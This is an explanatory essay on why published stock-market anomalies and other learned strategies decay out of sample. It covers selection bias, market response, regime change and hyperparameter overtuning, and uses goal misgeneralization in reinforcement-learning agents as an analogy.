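# Why Learned Strategies Fail in New Regimes, and What the Decay of Published Market Anomalies Shows

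## Background: strategies, market anomalies and trained agents

A learned strategy is a rule for acting that comes from past data. An investor may notice in decades of share prices that firms with a certain trait tended to earn higher returns, and start buying such firms. An engineer may let a program play a video game millions of times until it wins reliably. At first, the only evidence that the rule works is its good record on the data that produced it, and many such rules fail once conditions change. Finance researchers call this decay or overfitting, and machine-learning researchers call it a failure to generalise.

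The accruals rule is a well-documented case from finance. Accruals are the part of a firm's reported earnings that it has not yet received as cash, such as sales that customers have still to pay for. Sloan (1996), in *Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows?*, ranked US firms by their accruals in each year from 1962 to 1991. Buying the tenth of firms with the lowest accruals and betting against the tenth with the highest would have earned 10.4% a year on average, with gains in 28 of the 30 years. Sloan's explanation was that earnings from accruals fade faster than earnings received in cash, and that share prices behaved as if investors had overlooked the difference. Green, Hand and Soliman (2011), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, found that the rule's US returns had shrunk and were no longer reliably positive on average. The anomaly may not have disappeared entirely,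 since the asset manager Alpha Architect points to later work in which it persists in some settings.

Trained agents can fail in a comparable way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on game levels that always had a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often missed it. Someone who saw only the 30 years of accruals returns, or only the agent's training scores, would have had little reason to expect the failure that followed.

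### From anomaly to strategy

An anomaly is a published pattern in which a measurable trait of firms or stocks predicts which stocks will earn higher returns. The trait may be a firm's size, its recent share-price gains or the ratio of its accounting value to its market value. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such traits from 80 studies and built portfolios from them. For nearly every trait, they ranked all stocks by it, bought the fifth that the original study favoured, sold short the fifth at the other end, and recorded the result each month.

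In an invented example, ten stocks trade on a market, and a study has reported higher returns for firms that receive more of their profit in cash. At the end of March, an investor ranks the ten stocks by that trait. The investor buys $50 of each of the two stocks in the top fifth and sells short $50 of each of the two in the bottom fifth. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return them. In April, the top two rise by 2.0% and 1.0%, an average of 1.5%, for a gain of $1.50. The bottom two rise by 1.4% and 0.4%, an average of 0.9%, so buying them back costs the investor $0.90 more than the sale brought in.

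The long-short return is the difference between the two averages, 0.6% before trading costs. If every stock had returned five percentage points less in April, both averages would have fallen by five points and the difference would still have been 0.6%. The design is attractive because it removes most of the market's general movement and leaves the effect of the trait. At the end of April, and of each month after that, the investor ranks the stocks again and replaces those that have left the extreme fifths. After a few decades the strategy has a record of several hundred monthly returns.

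Economists disagree about why such return differences exist. The favoured stocks may carry more risk, so that the extra return pays investors for bearing it. McLean and Pontiff cite the economist John Cochrane's argument that this kind of return should survive publicity, because investors who read about it still do not want the risk. Investors may instead misprice the stocks, as Sloan argued for accruals, in which case the difference should shrink once enough traders know of it. Or the pattern may be an accident of the sample and should disappear in new data, whether or not anyone has read the study.

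### Measuring a strategy's record

Researchers usually give long-short returns in basis points per month. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the April return in the example was 60 basis points. The 97 portfolios McLean and Pontiff built earned an average of 58.2 basis points a month, or roughly 7% a year, over the periods the original studies covered.

An average of that size can come from luck, and the t-statistic is the standard check. Suppose the invented strategy runs for 27 years, or 324 months, with a mean return of 60 basis points and a standard deviation of 300. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical month lies from the mean.) The standard error, which is the typical error in the estimated mean, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of months: 300 / 18, or about 16.7. The t-statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

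t = 60 / 16.7 = 3.6

If the true mean were zero, a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. Studies conventionally have to exceed that threshold, and the average t-statistic for the 97 portfolios was 3.55.

The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, measures return per unit of risk. O’Connor, in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, defines it as the mean of an investment's returns in excess of the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Short sales pay for the purchases in a long-short portfolio, so its return already counts as an excess return. The invented strategy has a monthly ratio of 60 / 300 = 0.2. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the annualised figure, 0.69. A simple relation connects it to the t-statistic:

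t = annualised Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

For the invented strategy this gives 0.69 × √27 = 3.6 again. Sloan's accruals portfolio had a t-statistic of 4.71 over 30 years, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.86. The relation also explains why short tests provide so little evidence. After five years, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.69 has an expected t-statistic of only about 1.5, which is too low to distinguish it confidently from a worthless one.

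Published anomalies tend to score well on both measures. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 of them and found a mean Sharpe ratio of 0.98 and a mean t-statistic of 4.52 within the original sample periods. Both measures are calculated only from returns in the sample, so they don't account for how many other traits the researcher tried first or for later changes. Falck and colleagues expected the in-sample t-statistic to predict later losses, but found that it did so only weakly.

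### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as the current screen of a game, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The designers write the rule that assigns rewards, for example ten points for reaching a coin and zero for everything else. The agent chooses its actions by another rule, the policy, which is usually a neural network and is learned rather than written by the designers. The policy starts out more or less random, and over many attempts the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

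A neural network uses the same numerical weights for every situation, so an adjustment made after one screen alters the agent's behaviour on many others, including screens it has never seen. Without this the method would be hopeless outside toy problems, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible screens. Even a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white, can take about 10^120 forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. On screens the agent never saw in training, reward did not shape the policy directly, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned.

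More data would shrink this gap but not close it. Langosco and colleagues note that in many applications nobody can collect training data with the same distribution as the data the system will meet in use. A distribution here is the set of situations that can arise and how often each one does. A robot's designers, for example, cannot film every building it will enter. The problem was more severe for an investor in 1996, because the returns of 2006 did not exist yet.

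An out-of-distribution test uses data or situations generated differently from those the strategy was learned on. Game levels qualify if they come from a generator with altered rules, but not if they are merely new levels from the same generator. No one can inspect the process that generates market history, so finance researchers speak more loosely of regimes. A regime is a period or set of conditions in which the relations a strategy relies on stay roughly stable, and a regime shift is a change from one regime to another. Dates alone do not show whether a new decade of returns belongs to the old regime or a new one.

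### What a fall in returns contains

Suppose a strategy earned 60 basis points a month in the original study and 25 afterwards. Four quantities lie behind those two numbers. The true return at discovery, *m*, is the average that the strategy would have gone on earning under unchanged conditions. Selection bias, *s*, is the overstatement that arises when researchers report a result because it was the best of many they tried; part of what made it the best was luck. The market response, *a*, is the return that disappears because others learn of the strategy and trade on it, bidding up the stocks it buys and pushing down the stocks it shorts. The last quantity, *c*, is change that would have come anyway, had nobody ever heard of the strategy: a new accounting rule, say, or a shift in how firms do business. Then:

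in-sample return = *m* + *s*

later return = *m* − *a* − *c*

fall = (*m* + *s*) − (*m* − *a* − *c*) = *s* + *a* + *c*

The true return cancels out of the fall. Two measurements remain for four unknowns, so very different histories can produce the same record, as these invented ones do (in basis points per month):

| History | *m* | *s* | *a* | *c* | In-sample return | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
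| Lucky sample | 25 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 25 |
| Imitation by traders | 60 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 60 | 25 |
| Changed conditions | 60 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Mixture | 40 | 20 | 30 | −15 | 60 | 25 |

An investor deciding whether to keep the strategy needs to know which row is true. If the original sample was lucky, the remaining 25 basis points are as reliable as they ever were. If imitation reduced the return, it may keep shrinking as more money arrives, though a trader who had kept the same discovery secret would still be earning 60. If conditions changed, the strategy's future depends on whether the old conditions come back. The mixture shows that *c* can be negative, in which case favourable conditions hide part of the loss.

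Chance also makes the comparison less certain. With a standard deviation of 300 basis points a month, the average over 156 later months has a standard error of about 24 basis points, so a single strategy's fall of 35 basis points could be mostly noise. Large collections of anomalies are useful because averaging across them reduces this noise. The average correlation between the 97 portfolios of McLean and Pontiff was only 0.033. If each were as volatile as the invented strategy, the standard error of their joint average over the same 156 months would be about 5 basis points.

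Averaging removes noise but does not separate *s*, *a* and *c*. To separate them, McLean and Pontiff split each strategy's history at the end of the original study's data and again at the month of publication, giving in-sample, post-sample and post-publication periods. The effect of selection bias should appear in full as soon as the sample ends, whereas a market response should come mainly after publication. The fall in returns from the in-sample to the post-sample period therefore estimates *s*. McLean and Pontiff treat this estimate as an upper bound because some traders act on working papers before publication, which adds a little of *a*. The bound also assumes that *c* did not raise returns during the post-sample period.

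If trading gradually becomes cheaper for everyone, returns should fall for many strategies in the same calendar years, whatever their publication dates. To remove such shared changes, McLean and Pontiff also compared each strategy's return with the average across all the strategies in the same month. This comparison does not remove a change that affects only one anomaly, such as a reform of the accounting figures behind it.

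Other evidence is harder to assign. Falck and colleagues found that the year of publication predicts decay better than anything else they tried, with newer anomalies losing more. Newer anomalies may come from a more exhaustive search of the same data, which would mean a larger *s*. Traders may also have become quicker to act on new research, which would mean a larger *a*. For the accruals rule, Green and colleagues attribute part of the decline to growth in hedge funds' assets and in their trading of the relevant stocks, which belongs under *a*. They give a weaker role to a shrinking of the signal, as the most extreme accruals became less extreme and the difference in persistence between accruals and cash flows changed, which belongs under *c*.

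Cheaper trading partly fits both terms. It would have come without publication, so it counts here as *c*, but it lowers a strategy's return by letting informed traders make more of the trades they already wanted to make. Counting it as *c* affects the total for each term. LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* summarises a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues that links 61% of the decay in 204 anomalies to rising market liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and a smaller share to publication.

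A low score alone doesn't show whether a trained agent has lost its skills or is using them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot completes 90 of 100 deliveries in the buildings where it trained and 20 of 100 in a new one. It may be bumping into walls and getting stuck, which is a capability failure, in which the agent has lost its competence and achieves nothing coherent. Or it may be travelling smoothly to the wrong door, because the right door was always red in the training buildings and is blue in this one. That would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that earned equal or similar reward in training. The definition given by Langosco and colleagues requires both low reward and behaviour that still looks directed at some goal. Telling the two failures apart requires watching where the robot goes, because it completes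 20 deliveries in both cases. More steering practice would help with the first failure but not the second, since that robot already steers well.

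## Selection bias: results that looked better than they were

Selection bias, the *s* in the fall in returns, is already fixed when a study is published. It can show up later even if nothing in the market changes, because the strategy keeps earning its true mean return without the luck that helped get it published.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, write a reported effect as a sum:

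reported effect = true effect + author error + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance in the particular months studied. Author error is any mistake unrelated to statistical noise, whether intentional, such as a fabricated return, or accidental, such as a bug in the code. Across all studies, published or not, both errors might average zero. But if journals publish only large effects, they publish too many studies whose errors happened to be positive. The average published effect is then larger than the average true effect in those same studies, and selection bias is the difference between the two.

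Selection bias can arise without misconduct. If a hundred researchers each test one strategy and journals publish only the best five results, the bias is the same as if one researcher had tested all hundred and reported only those five.

A second researcher who rebuilds a strategy from the same data will usually expose fraud or a coding error, but exposing luck takes new data, because the original data still contains the lucky months. Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt stock anomalies and got t-statistics that matched the originals on average, so they treat author error as minor for these anomalies and concentrate on sampling error.

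A true effect that later fades belongs under *a* or *c* instead. A longer sample would have reduced the selection bias, but even the most careful original study could not have prevented a true effect from fading.

### A thousand useless strategies

Suppose researchers test 1,000 strategies whose true mean return is exactly zero. Each t-statistic is then pure noise, roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 2.5% of such draws exceed 1.96, so about 25 strategies look reliably profitable. (Another 25 or so fall below −1.96, and a researcher willing to reverse the trade could report those too.)

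The average t-statistic of the 25 follows from the normal curve. It equals the height of the curve at 1.96 divided by the probability of landing beyond it:

0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.3

With the standard error of 16.7 basis points from the earlier invented strategy, the 25 studies would report an average return of about 39 basis points a month, or 4.7% a year. Each strategy's expected later return is zero, so the expected decay is 100%, even though no trader has read the studies and market conditions haven't changed.

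Raising the threshold to 3.0 removes most of the 25, but on average between one and two of the 1,000 still exceed it, and the best has an expected t-statistic of about 3.2. A reader who saw only that one, and did not know about the other 999, would think the evidence was strong. How much to trust a t-statistic therefore depends on which other strategies people tried.

### How much of a t-statistic to believe

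The shrinkage rule makes that dependence exact. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, derive it by splitting each strategy's t-statistic into two parts:

t = θ + δ

Here θ is the true mean return divided by its standard error, and δ is noise with variance 1, because a t-statistic measures returns in standard errors. We assume that θ is normally distributed across strategies with mean zero and variance σ², and that it is independent of δ.

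1. Variances of independent quantities add, so Var(t) = σ² + 1.
2. For normal variables, the best estimate of θ given t is a straight line, with slope Cov(θ, t) / Var(t).
3. The noise is unrelated to θ, so Cov(θ, t) = σ², which by step 1 equals Var(t) − 1.
4. The best estimate of θ is therefore t × (Var(t) − 1) / Var(t), or t × [1 − 1/Var(t)].
5. Multiplying both sides by the standard error turns t-statistics back into returns:

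adjusted return = observed return × [1 − 1/Var(t)]

The factor in brackets is the share of the spread in t-statistics that comes from real differences between strategies. A strategy with an observed return of 60 basis points a month and a t-statistic of 3.6 fares very differently in different company:

| Var(t) across all strategies tried | Factor | Adjusted return (basis points a month) |
|---|---|---|
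| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.09 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 4.00 | 0.75 | 45 |
| 10.00 | 0.90 | 54 |

The first row is the case of the 1,000 useless strategies. The second uses the variance that Chen and Welch found for published anomalies among larger US stocks after 2005.

The rule needs no further correction for publication if publication depended only on the t-statistic, because a reader who knows t learns nothing more about θ from the paper's acceptance. But Var(t) has to describe everything researchers tried, including unpublished results. Few published t-statistics fall below about 2, so their variance is the wrong one to use. Chen and Zimmermann instead assume that results above 2 all have the same chance of publication and that results below 2 have none. They then find the σ that makes the part of the curve above 2 fit the published t-statistics. This σ is about 3, which gives the last row of the table.

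Shrinking toward zero also assumes that the strategies people try earn nothing on average. If they do earn something, the estimate should shrink toward that average instead. With a common mean of 10 basis points, equal volatility and a variance of 1.09, the 60 basis points would shrink to about 14 rather than 5. Chen and Welch leave open which target to use, but they point out that the average of published anomalies is itself a product of selection, which makes it a doubtful one.

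### Are most published anomalies false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that the usual threshold for statistical significance makes no sense after hundreds of papers have searched for return patterns. They wanted new findings to reach a t-statistic above 3.0 and concluded that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

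As part of their case, they counted how many of 296 published significant findings would fail stricter tests. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, 158 would fail. Two other methods, applied at various levels of strictness, rejected between 80 and 142. The Bonferroni correction is severe. For 1,000 strategies and a 5% error rate, it requires a t-statistic of about 4.1, which keeps the chance of admitting even one useless strategy to 5% or less.

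Chen and Zimmermann object that failing such a test does not make a finding false. The strategy in the table, with a t-statistic of 3.6, would fail a hurdle of 4.1. But if Var(t) is 10, the best estimate of its true mean return is still 54 basis points a month, and the probability that this mean is zero or negative is below one in a thousand.

The false discovery rate is the share of significant findings whose true return is zero. Chen and Zimmermann simulated the statistical model that Harvey and colleagues had estimated, and found a rate of 8.8% at the usual t-statistic hurdle of 1.96. The rate fell to 5% at a hurdle of 2.3 and to 1% at 3.0. But 81% of the findings that cleared 1.96 but would fail 3.0 were true in the model. On these numbers, it is wrong to say that most significant findings are false. The remaining dispute is over how many real discoveries to give up to avoid a false one.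 An investor about to commit money might reasonably give up more than a researcher would.

Even then, the exact hurdle is hard to defend. Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, points out that choosing a hurdle requires knowledge of unpublished results, which researchers can only extrapolate. Chen and Zimmermann cite a standard error of about 1.0 on such hurdles, so the data barely distinguish a hurdle of 3.0 from one of 2.0. Estimates about published findings alone, such as the shrinkage factor for them, are more reliable because published data are plentiful.

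*Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument that doesn't need a full model. Useless strategies pass the hurdle of 2 about 5% of the time. Suppose that 20 of every 100 strategies tried pass it. Even if all 100 were useless, luck would account for only about five passes, so at least 15 of the 20, or 75%, must be real. The 20% figure comes from mechanical searches through accounting data with no theory behind them, including one of 29,000 ratios. A tighter version of the bound raises the minimum real share to 91%.

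The argument holds only if researchers with a theory do at least as well as a blind search. This assumption seems modest, but nobody can check it without seeing the abandoned projects. "True" here means only that the strategy's mean return was not zero. Chen does not test whether the published explanations are right or whether the returns lasted.

The largest t-statistics are hard to attribute to luck, even if researchers abandoned many projects. Among 207 anomalies that Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt, 74 had t-statistics above 4.0. Under a normal distribution, researchers would have had to try about 1.2 million useless strategies to get that many. Simulations based on the anomalies' actual returns, which have fatter tails, lower the figure to roughly 700,000, still far more than finance researchers could plausibly have tried by hand.

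### How large the bias is, and when it shows

A true finding can still be overstated. Chen and Zimmermann put the average overstatement at 10% to 15% of in-sample returns, drawing on estimates by three separate teams. Harvey and colleagues' model gives 13%, so the two sides of the dispute nearly agree on the size of the bias.

These figures depend on assumptions about the shape of the distribution, so independent evidence is valuable. McLean and Pontiff compared in-sample with post-sample returns and found a fall of 26%. But their post-sample periods were only about four years long, so the standard error is around 10 percentage points. Chen and Zimmermann concede that, loosely speaking, this test alone allows for a bias anywhere between zero and 46%.

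They also argue from the timing of the decline. Luck in one month's return has almost no bearing on the next month's, since the average correlation between consecutive months is 7% and disappears by the third. Any part of the return that was due to luck should therefore vanish within months of the sample's end. Instead, the average return of their anomalies was down by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten.

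Chen and Zimmermann plot a trailing three-year average, which would show even a sudden drop as a gradual decline over three years. The early part of the decline therefore doesn't show how fast the drop was. The continued decline after the third year is informative, because a one-off loss of luck would have left the line flat from then on.

Their preferred split of the 50% decline is about 12 percentage points of selection bias and 38 points of real change in expected returns. For a strategy that earned 60 basis points in-sample and 30 later, *s* would be about 7 basis points, and traders' response and changed conditions would account for the other 23. The exact split is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute most of the decline to *s*, because the decline took ten years and luck in the original sample should not persist beyond that sample.

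Selection bias may be unusually mild among stock anomalies, since researchers use the same databases and much the same simple method. It looks worse in forecasts of the whole stock market's return. Chen and Zimmermann discuss 21 predictors that seemed to work in real time in the original papers. When Goyal, Welch and Zafirov retested them on extended data, none was significant at the 1% level and only six were at the 5% level, so luck could explain much of the literature on these forecasts.

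### Traits that predict decay

The average bias is 12%, but some strategies may have looked good almost entirely by luck. Falck and colleagues looked for warning signs that an investor could have measured before the decay. They kept the 60 of their 72 anomalies that had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3, and calculated the share of each ratio that remained after publication. The median was 55%. They then tested whether about a dozen traits predicted this share. Some traits were signs of overfitting, and others were signs that large traders could easily exploit the strategy.

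Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation in the share of its Sharpe ratio that an anomaly kept. The expected share fell by about five percentage points with each later year, from roughly 75% for an anomaly published in 1995 to roughly 25% for one published in 2005.

More complex anomalies also tended to decay more. Those whose formula needed more than two operations kept 43% on average, against 92% for simpler ones. Every extra operation multiplies the number of formulas a researcher could have tried. Anomalies that depended on a few extreme observations also tended to decay more, as one would expect if some of those observations were luck.

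The in-sample t-statistic, by contrast, only weakly predicted decay. Anomalies below the hurdle of 3.0 lost about 15 percentage points more than the rest, a difference well within the noise. The shrinkage rule helps explain this, because it removes the same percentage from every strategy, whatever its t-statistic. A strategy with a high t-statistic should therefore have a high later return, but not necessarily a low percentage decay.

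The search for warning signs is also open to selection bias, because Falck and colleagues tested about a dozen traits on 60 anomalies or fewer. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would require a t-statistic of about 3. Publication year is well above that threshold at 5.1, sensitivity to extreme observations is right at it, and the number of operations is below it at 2.7.

The strongest predictor is also the hardest to interpret, because it fits both researchers searching harder and investors trading on the results faster. Formulas became more complex over the years, which suggests harder searching. In-sample Sharpe ratios stayed flat while post-sample ratios fell, but either explanation would produce that pattern. Researchers may have kept searching until a result looked as good as earlier ones, or a growing hedge fund industry may have traded away the returns of sound strategies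 sooner.

The US data end in 2014, so the post-publication record of an anomaly published in 2005 falls entirely in a period of cheap electronic trading, while the record of one published in 1985 includes years before it. Differences by publication year therefore also reflect shared changes in the market, the *c* of the decomposition.

Falck and colleagues combined the overfitting signs into one index and the arbitrage signs into another. Together with publication year, the two indices explained 47% of the variation, and dropping the arbitrage index lowered that only to 45%. This favours overfitting, though less than it appears to, because publication year may already account for much of the arbitrage effect.

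They also found that performance weakened quickly, starting about a year and a half before publication, and suggest that the decline may have been too fast for traders to have caused. But luck doesn't explain the timing well either. If the original results were lucky, performance should have dropped when the sample ended, which for McLean and Pontiff's anomalies was typically several years before publication. The decline began closer to the time when working papers circulate.

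### Choosing models on the same validation set

Machine-learning engineers face the same problem whenever they tune a model. They try many combinations of the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree, score each on a validation set (examples kept out of training) and keep the best. The best validation score is partly luck, like the t-statistics of the 25 useless strategies. A separate test set that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate.

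This setting isolates selection bias better than market data can. If the test examples come from the same process as the validation examples, then nobody has traded on the result and no conditions have changed, so the whole gap between validation and test results is selection bias, *s*.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish two consequences. The first is an inflated score, which is harmless if the search still selects the best configuration. The second, which they call overtuning, is that the search replaces a configuration with one whose true error is higher. Suppose the first configuration tried has a true error of 15%, a later one has 12%, and the search finally selects one with 13% because its validation score was better by chance. Tuning reduced the error by three percentage points and then gave back one of them, so the relative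 overtuning is one third. A value above 1 means the final configuration is worse than the first.

A reanalysis of tuning runs from seven large studies left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved true performance at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning left a model worse than the starting one. Overtuning was almost absent in one study but affected more than half the runs in two others.

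Schneider and colleagues report, however, that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little sign of substantial overfitting on the competition site Kaggle, even though contestants there repeatedly submit models for scoring on the same public test set.

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. For a model with a true error rate of 10%, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points on 200 validation examples and 0.21 on 20,000. If an engineer picks the best of 100 equally good models whose scores vary independently, the winner will look about 5.3 points better than it is on the small set and 0.5 points better on the large one. Real gaps are smaller, because models scored on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. Schneider and colleagues also identify small datasets as the main concern.

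Reserving a further set of examples for the final choice, the obvious remedy for selection bias, can produce worse models. It did so in a study of 118 datasets by Lévesque (2018), summarised by Schneider and colleagues, presumably because it left less data for everything else. Drawing a fresh split into training and validation examples for each configuration worked better, since no configuration could then be chosen just because it suited one particular split.

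## Decay after publication: markets that respond to a strategy

When investors trade on a strategy, they move share prices, so later buyers pay more for the same future profits and earn less. An engineer's choice of model has no such effect on the validation examples. Most attempts to measure the market's response, *a*, start from McLean and Pontiff's work.

### Three periods in one regression

McLean and Pontiff's data run to 2013. On average, an anomaly has 323 months of in-sample returns, 56 post-sample months before publication and 156 months after it. They fitted one regression to all of these, about 52,000 monthly returns:

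R(i, t) = α(i) + β₁ × S(i, t) + β₂ × P(i, t) + noise

R(i, t) is the long-short return of anomaly i in month t. S is 1 in post-sample months, P is 1 in post-publication months, and both are 0 otherwise. Each anomaly has its own constant α(i), called a fixed effect, so the regression measures how far each anomaly's return fell from its own in-sample level.

The estimates were −15.0 basis points for β₁ and −33.7 for β₂. Compared with the average in-sample return of 58.2 basis points, returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. Both falls are measured from the in-sample level, so the 58% includes the 26%. McLean and Pontiff rejected both the hypothesis that returns did not change after publication and the hypothesis that they disappeared entirely. If the true sizes of the two falls were equal, a gap this wide would occur only about 2% of the time.

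Simple averages give slightly different percentages from the regression. The mean return was 58.2 basis points in-sample, 40.2 post-sample and 26.4 post-publication, which implies falls of 31% and 55%. A simple average counts every anomaly once, whereas the regression gives more weight to anomalies with long records. Suppose anomaly A falls from 70 basis points to 30 and has 240 months of returns on each side of publication. Anomaly B falls from 50 to 40 and has 240 months before publication but only 80 after. The simple average falls by 25 basis points, from 60 to 35. The regression weights A's fall of 40 twice as heavily as B's fall of 10, and estimates a fall of 30.

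McLean and Pontiff estimate the effect of publication by subtracting the out-of-sample fall in returns before publication from the total fall after it, so the estimate depends on how the falls are measured. It is 32 percentage points with the regression and 24 with simple averages.

### The argument for informed trading

McLean and Pontiff credit those 32 points to traders who learned of the anomalies from journals. Their argument has four premises:

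1. Selection bias, *s*, explains at most the post-sample fall of 26%, since it appears in full as soon as the sample ends.
2. Publication cannot make the original sample any luckier, so the further fall of 32 points has some other cause.
3. The cause is not a change that affected all anomalies in the same calendar months, because the fall survives when the regression removes such changes.
4. Returns that were payment for risk would have survived publication.

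They conclude that the returns came at least partly from mispricing, and that informed trading removed 32% or more of the in-sample average.

The 32% fall attributed to publication is less certain than "or more" suggests. When McLean and Pontiff removed the shared monthly movements, returns fell by 17.9 basis points (31%) after the sample ended and 31.0 basis points (53%) after publication, which leaves only about 23 percentage points for publication. However, informed traders may also have caused some of the post-sample fall. If selection bias is nearer the 12% that Chen and Zimmermann prefer, about half of the 26% post-sample fall came from something other than luck.

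Neither luck nor publication neatly explains the year-by-year returns. Returns in the first 12 months after the sample ended were as high as in-sample returns, although the effect of luck should have disappeared immediately. They were then more than 20 basis points below in-sample returns until publication and for the first two years after it. The shortfall grew to 40.8 basis points in the third year and 43.3 in the fourth, shrank to 20.5 in the fifth, and averaged 33.9 after that. A delayed response to publication is plausible, since some investors read a paper years later, though others read the draft. But each of these estimates is based on few months of data, and McLean and Pontiff advise interpreting them cautiously.

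### Traces of the traders

If investors act on published research, trading in the stocks involved should rise as the anomaly's returns fall. After adjusting for the general growth in trading, McLean and Pontiff found that volume in the stocks an anomaly buys or shorts was about 9% above its in-sample level after the sample ended and about 19% above it after publication.

Short interest, the share of a firm's stock that investors have sold short, is more specific evidence because it shows which stocks investors are betting against. In-sample, it was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks an anomaly shorts than among those it buys. After publication, the gap widened to 0.46 points. McLean and Pontiff did not remove calendar effects from this comparison, and short selling grew across the market during these decades, so part of the widening might have happened without publication.

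The correlations between anomalies are harder to explain without a response to publication. Before an anomaly was published, its return tended to be 0.75% higher when the average return of other unpublished anomalies was 1% higher, and it had almost no relation to the returns of published ones. After publication, its return tended to be only 0.07% higher when the average for unpublished anomalies was 1% higher, but 0.64% higher when the average for other published ones was. We would expect this if the same funds trade many published anomalies and move money into or out of all of them together. A general fall in trading costs would not make the correlations depend on which anomalies had been published.

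Evidence on the costs of arbitrage is weaker. An anomaly among stocks that are expensive or risky to trade should fall less after publication, since fewer traders can profit from correcting it. McLean and Pontiff scored the anomalies on five traits, including firm size, the gap between buying and selling prices, and idiosyncratic risk (price swings peculiar to one firm, which a trader cannot hedge with other stocks), and combined the five into an index. Only dollar trading volume was clearly related to the size of the fall. The level of returns did vary, however. An anomaly whose stocks ranked ten percentage points higher for idiosyncratic risk earned about 21 basis points a month more before publication and about 20 more afterwards. This fits a market in which traders had removed the opportunities that were cheap to trade before any paper appeared, but it is little evidence of what publication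 did.

McLean and Pontiff also point out that returns fell most for anomalies with high in-sample returns, as they would if traders pursued the best opportunities. An anomaly with an in-sample return one standard deviation above the average lost an extra 22 basis points a month after publication, but the extra loss was already 21 basis points in the post-sample period. Selection bias would produce the same pattern, since the shrinkage rule takes more basis points off a higher return.

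### A control group of unpublished ratios

Testing the effect of publication directly requires comparing published strategies with unpublished ones that looked equally good in the same years. Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann built such a comparison group by computing 29,000 ratios from firms' accounts, without any theory of which should matter. For each published anomaly, they kept the ratios whose long-short t-statistic exceeded 2 in the original study's sample period, roughly 6,000 of them, and followed the anomaly and the ratios afterwards. The blogger himaginary (2026) reproduces the opening and conclusion of their paper in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*

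The published anomalies kept 53% of their in-sample return and the mined ratios kept 51%. If publication had caused most of the decay, the mined ratios should have kept far more. The mined ratios also captured more than noise. When Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann mined 3,160 portfolios formed from the letters in stocks' ticker symbols, those that passed the same hurdle earned about nothing afterwards.

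The timing of the decay also suggests that publication was not the cause. The strongest ratios that a search could have found in 1980 belong to four themes: corporate investment, external financing, accruals and inventories, and earnings surprises. Twenty such ratios earned on average 104% of their earlier return from 1981 to 2004, and 40% of it after 2004. Journals covered the themes at very different times. Early work on earnings surprises appeared in 1984, while the main papers on investment appeared in 2004 and 2008. If publication had caused the decay, the earnings-surprise ratios should have weakened long before 2004, but they kept almost all of their return up to that year.

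A regression in the same study produced a similar result. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann scaled every published anomaly to an in-sample return of 100 and found an average post-sample fall of 42 for those without a risk-based explanation. When they added a term for months after 2004, the estimated fall associated with that period was 60, and the post-sample effect dropped to about zero. The post-sample estimate had a standard error of 14.5, though, so a post-sample fall of about 25 is still consistent with the data. McLean and Pontiff, whose data ended in 2013, had allowed for a break in 1993 and found it made little difference to the publication effect.

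The mined ratios may not have been a clean control group because, as Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann acknowledge, they overlap considerably with published ideas. A fund that read about asset growth and shorted fast-growing firms would also have reduced the returns on dozens of unpublished ratios that measure growth in some other way. Publication would then have caused the mined ratios to decay too, and the comparison would hide its effect. To check, the three researchers excluded every ratio with a correlation above 0.5 with an anomaly whose sample had already ended. The remaining ratios with higher t-statistics than the published anomaly still performed much like it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a ratio unrelated to earlier anomalies may resemble one published later.

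Anomalies with a risk-based explanation decayed as well. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann read the original papers and found that they attributed 36 anomalies to risk, 117 to mispricing and 46 to neither. The risk-based group lost about 71% of its return. The evidence for this decay was very strong, though the difference from the other groups was only marginally significant. For example, one paper found that firms with large real estate holdings earn higher returns because they are more exposed to bad economic shocks, and supported this with a detailed model of the economy fitted to US data. From the end of the sample in 2005 to 2022, the strategy earned one basis point a month.

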